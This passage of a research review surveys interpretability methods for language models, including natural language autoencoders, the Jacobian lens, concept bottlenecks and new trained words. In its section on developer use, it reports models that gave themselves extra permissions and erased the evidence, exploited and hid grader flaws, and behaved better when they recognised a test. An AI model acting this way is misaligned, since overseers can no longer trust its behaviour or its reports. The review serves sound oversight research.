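Oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) does without such questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

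L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

For Anthropic's models, the rebuilt activations, R(z), captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The verbaliser learns to write readable English from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, rather than from the reconstruction loss. The researchers train it on these summaries first, and a penalty then keeps its style close to that of the summaries.

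Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without conveying much about its content, just as a library's shelf mark leads a reader to one book but reveals little about the plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes classified the same activations better than his system did.

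The error rates support the objection. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When an NLA described the text the model was reading, 64% of its claims about the theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about people or other named things and 24% of its claims about details. Who gave the apple to whom is a detail, so an NLA may be least reliable on the information that distinguishes roles.

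The same post reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, in which Claude wrote false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting NLA captured 68% of the variation, almost as much as the normal version's 70%, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. It may have done so well because the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this word matters a great deal for rebuilding the activation. In the normal version, further training lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

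Still, the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words in the descriptions mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did only slightly worse. They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model wrote. As Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the NLA's description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then switched to the new rhyme.

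A verbaliser's output can depend on more than the text around the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, that read exactly the same text. The verbaliser produced a different answer for each version, which the common suspicion that it merely rewrites the text cannot explain.

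Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of a student who wrote an essay in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

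Every measure improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the rebuilt activations kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems. A short final stage that rewarded true claims made the descriptions considerably more accurate. In an earlier run that used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to produce vague descriptions.

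A legible concept should also help people predict what a model will do in new cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour this way. An investigator proposes edits to a prompt and measures whether each one changes how often the behaviour occurs. For example, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it made this error. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other methods that read activations did not improve predictions of the effects of such edits over reading the transcript alone. By this standard, the descriptions have not yet made the models' concepts more legible.

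### Words a model is ready to use

A different approach looks for the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their tool the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the running vector h at layer ℓ and token t would alter the final layer's vector at that token and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

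J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t

The result is one matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix and then applying the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because of the averaging, the scores reflect what the activation tends to make the model output in general, regardless of what the model is about to output in the current text.

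In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, its answer changed to "rugby".

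They use the term *J-space component* for the part of an activation that a few such directions can account for. About 25 directions are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations. But this part largely controls what the model can report. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into the J-space component and the rest, then used each part separately to replace one concept with another. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-space component, and in 5% when they used the rest.

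Removing the most active J-space directions also affected some tasks much more than others. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and pick the odd one out, but it completed analogies much worse than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. This might mean that relational thinking depends on the J-space more than judgments of similarity do. But the task format could also explain the difference, because the model had to produce a word to complete an analogy and only had to choose one to pick the odd one out.

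If the lens shows "gift" when a model reads about the teacher's apple, that is good evidence for the label, especially if swapping "gift" for "bribe" changes how the story continues. The model may still be using the concept even if "gift" doesn't appear. For example, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued one passage with an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked what part of speech should come next.

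The basic lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, so it could show "gift" but probably not "forbidden fruit". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method for longer phrases. The method uses the text and a clue about the first token to complete candidate phrases, then compares each with the activation.

### How developers used these methods in 2026

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions had sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of the language it replied in. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The descriptions did not have to be exactly right to be useful, because the researchers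 could check the training data.

According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers also used NLAs in two later assessments. In the first, done while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that was not mentioned in the prompt or its answer. In the second, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

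Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a test with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the model's odd habits. In earlier work, agents with an SAE had succeeded only if the SAE had been trained on the same special documents as the model. Agents with an NLA could succeed without that training, although the NLA started as a copy of the model, so its weights already held some information from the documents. An NLA for a later layer described particular habits but not the motive behind them.

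Much of this work concerns whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its responses. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met the criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

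The rate also fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction for being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state for "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way. As with the apple's four labels, new inputs could help distinguish the two possibilities. A genuine customer might paste in a question that reads like an exam, and a tester might mention that an evaluation is under way, then send an ordinary-looking request in a later message. A state for artificial prompts should respond more to the customer's question than to the tester's request, while a state for being tested should show the opposite pattern.

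Gurnee and colleagues provide causal evidence on the same question. In some safety tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words, some models showed harmful tendencies they had not shown before. So the models were using these directions, and an assessment based only on their ordinary answers would have been too favourable.

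## Can people and AI systems come to share concepts?

Every method of reading a model's concepts ends by describing a state inside the model in human words, which works well only if people have a concept that fits. If people and models arrive at the same concepts independently, a good label usually exists and someone has to find it. Otherwise, developers have to change the model's concepts, or people have to learn new ones.

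### Would different learners find the same concepts?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that different learners in the same environment tend to settle on the same useful summaries of it. For example, a gas has a vast number of molecules, but its temperature captures nearly everything that can be inferred about one part of it from a distant part. A person or machine that studies gases for long enough should therefore develop something like the concept of temperature.

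Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when two learners can count on this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant parts of a gas. They explain what they see with hidden variables, or *latents*, which may differ. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

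According to the first, once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about one part of the gas by examining the other. In the second, H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, so she can work out the temperature from either part.

If Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can calculate hers, because Bob's latent must also meet the first condition and so must contain everything the two parts share, including the temperature. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this result, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and hers has to be recoverable from either. The result holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

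The proof doesn't require things to look alike. Suppose all mourners in a town wear the same colour. Any one funeral reveals the colour, and once a visitor knows it, attending one funeral doesn't help them predict the colours at another. The custom is therefore a natural latent for people who go to funerals there. But the proof assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, and someone who has seen only funerals in another country may expect a different colour.

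The second condition is harder to meet for roles within a single story. A reader may need both the warning and the punishment to tell that an apple was forbidden, and the condition fails if neither is enough alone. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, so finding Alice's concept in Bob's latent could still be very difficult if the latent consists of millions of numbers.

### Do language models have our concepts?

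Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have good candidates for what the words mean. They also cite the work behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, though later studies have weakened that evidence.

*Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word. Llama3-70B named 80% of objects correctly after one example of the task and 89% after 24. The researchers also gave the model a false example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless symbol. When this was the only example, the model repeated the symbol, but it shifted to the right word as they added correct examples of other objects.

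The researchers used the model's vector just before its answer as its representation of the concept. They measured how similar these vectors were to one another and compared the pattern of similarities across prompts. The pattern after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120, so it depended little on which examples the model had seen. Among 67 models, those that named over 70% of the objects correctly had similar patterns, while those that scored below 50% differed from one another. The similarity among the more accurate models might reflect the structure of the world, but the models also learned from similar text, which could explain it too.

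The vectors also matched human judgments fairly well, predicting 63% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 48% for older word vectors. Because people don't always choose consistently, the highest achievable score is about 68%. In a study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, an image encoder reached a similar level only after being fitted to human choices.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between models and people. They used classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as whether a chair is a good example of furniture. They then grouped the items by their vectors in each of more than 40 models. In each model's best layer, agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

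Within categories, the models matched human judgments poorly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In most models, the closeness of an item's vector to the vector for its category's name correlated with human typicality ratings at less than 0.2. Shani and colleagues needed access to the vectors, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5.

They also measured how efficiently people and models group things, using a score that combines two costs:

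L = I + βD, where I = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ_c n_c log₂ n_c

N is the number of items and n_c is the number in group c. I is the number of bits needed to specify an item's group. For eight items in two groups of four, I is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and for eight items each in its own group, it is 3 bits. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets the weight given to D. A low score means a few compact groups cover all the items.

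The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep concepts that are less efficient but more useful for flexible reasoning. However, the comparison favours the models, because D measures distances between a model's own vectors, and the program that formed the models' groups makes these distances small. Human categories would probably look loose by this measure even if the model understood them perfectly.

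Under this score, compression could work against role categories. An apple, a scarf and a watch can all be gifts, but their vectors may be far apart, which would give a group called "gifts" a large D. A system that only minimised L would probably put the scarf with the coats. Language models are instead trained to predict text, and a word for gifts helps with that. Both studies compared models with people mainly on what kind of thing an object is, so they do not show whether models and people share concepts of roles.

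### Building human concepts in

Developers can also force a model to use human concepts. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first predicts a list of concepts that people have named. A second stage then has to work out the answer from these predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the answer. For an X-ray of a knee, the list might include bone spurs, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that entry and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on X-rays and photographs of birds. However, people had to label the concepts in the training images.

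The named entries can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a bottleneck model reads stories and predicts whether a character will come to harm, using only the concepts "gift", "theft" and "forbidden". None of these concepts distinguishes the teacher's apple from Snow White's. The first stage could still give the teacher's apple a "gift" score of 0.91 and Snow White's a score of 0.97. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second stage could learn that scores above 0.95 mean danger.

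Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight kinds of story, whereas three scores from 0 to 1 with two decimal places can distinguish 101³, or more than a million. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the hidden signal in this example, but the model could no longer distinguish the two apples, so its accuracy would fall unless someone added "poisoned" to the list. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported that the natural remedies for leakage did not fully work.

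Radiologists can name the signs of arthritis, but it isn't clear who could write the list for roles and stories. Propp's functions might be a start for Russian fairy tales. However, a list based on one culture's customs could misdescribe another's, and somebody would have to label thousands of stories.

A plain list also does not record who did what. "Gift: yes" is correct whether the pupil gives the apple to the teacher or the teacher gives it to the pupil. A bottleneck that records roles would need entries such as GIVES(pupil, apple, teacher), with slots for the network to fill. People could then read the roles directly, but only those that somebody had included.

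### Learning from AlphaZero

A study of chess suggests that people may also be able to learn a machine's concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025).

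AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that the search preferred with weaker ones. They recorded the network's activations after each move, z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for a weaker one, and looked for a direction v that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

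‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so keeping it small makes most of them zero and the direction simpler. A working program must also exclude v = 0, which trivially satisfies the constraints. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

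They then filtered the directions for teachability. For each one, they collected positions that strongly showed the concept and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to imitate the final version's moves on some of them. They tested this student on the rest and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and did the same for human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed v more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test is imperfect because grandmasters may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

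The four participants, who included the former world champions Vladimir Kramnik and Hou Yifan, first attempted a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
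| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of players who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues used such a control for the student network but not for people, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts.

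The grandmasters' comments suggest they understood at least some of the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to a square it could have reached directly. One grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, he or she called the detour "clever" and explained why the pawn move weakened Black. This player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

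The researchers think this concept involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The solution to another of its puzzles is a quiet queen move that stops a knight from advancing, so the two positions are alike more in their plan than in how they look. The study is therefore some evidence that people can learn a machine's relational concepts. But chess has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, which stories and customs lack. The participants also learned from examples, without having to put the concepts into words.

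### Giving a model new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words because they divide the world into different concepts. If researchers label a unit in a network "sentiment", they may assume that it matches what people mean by the word, whereas a new name reminds them that it might not. Users who know a new word can also combine it with others, for example to ask for something short or formal that fits the concept.

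One objection to inventing new words is that existing ones could describe any concept, given enough space. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but compare it to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. This inconvenience is a good reason to invent words, but it doesn't show that people need them to understand AI. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it.

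They disagree with those who expect larger models to converge with people. They argue that a system with superhuman abilities has, by definition, learned something people don't yet know how to do. The chess study gives this argument some support.

Their method adds a new token w to a model's vocabulary and trains only its vector, e_w:

minimise over e_w: E[ℒ(x, y_c, y_r)]

The prompt x contains the new word. The answer y_c fits the intended concept, and y_r doesn't. The loss ℒ falls as the model becomes more likely to give y_c relative to y_r. The model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

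In one experiment, researchers tried to capture a model's own concept of a good answer. Google's Gemma model scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma's average score for them was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The difference is small, but the word did reveal a pattern in Gemma's scoring. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

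In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven behaviours in a small version of Gemma 3, then replaced each word in the prompt with an explanation of it. A good explanation should produce the same behaviour as the word. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each version of the prompt closed.

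| Behaviour | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long explanations based on Gemma's replies to twelve questions about each word. If Gemma's replies were flattering, Gemini could have noticed the flattery even if Gemma never described it. The researchers suspect that something similar happened with the word for using "like".

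When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for one-word synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. Both models come from Google, so the models may have learned it from similar training.

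An explanation that works on a model can therefore still mean little to a person, so only a test with people could show whether it makes a concept understandable to them.

Plain English may also be enough for concepts that already have names. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words in Mistral 7B, an open model, one for short answers and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. For short answers, the new word and an ordinary instruction each closed about 95% of the gap. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word closed 69% of the gap and the instruction 86%, but only 23% of the gap closed when the prompt contained both new words.

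The words did better than fine-tuning on the same examples, and each required training only 4,096 numbers instead of about 3.4 million. But the model fine-tuned to give short answers sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and Park and colleagues did not look for better training settings.

New words should be more useful for concepts that are hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that would be more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead.

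### What each approach costs

| Approach | Cost in performance | What it assumes | Trials on concepts that don't rest on resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Small with a good list, larger if the list leaves out something important | People can name and label the concepts in advance | The best-known tests use visible features, such as bone spurs |
| Teaching people | None for the system, but it takes experts' time | The concept is a simple direction in the network, and people can learn it from examples | Chess plans (Schut and colleagues), but no stories or customs |
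| New words | None without the word, and apparently little with it (Park and colleagues) | One vector can capture the concept, and suitable examples exist | Mostly length, style and accuracy, with flattery perhaps the closest to a social role |

New words seem the most promising of these approaches for roles. They don't require a complete list of concepts, and a new noun helped Goldwater and Markman's participants pick out a shared role.

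Developers could teach a model a word using stories about gifts that harm whoever accepts them, then test whether it applies the word to a free program with a virus but not to King Arthur's sword. People could learn the word from the same stories and take the same test. If a person and the model disagreed about a new case, the supervisor would know that the two had learned different concepts.
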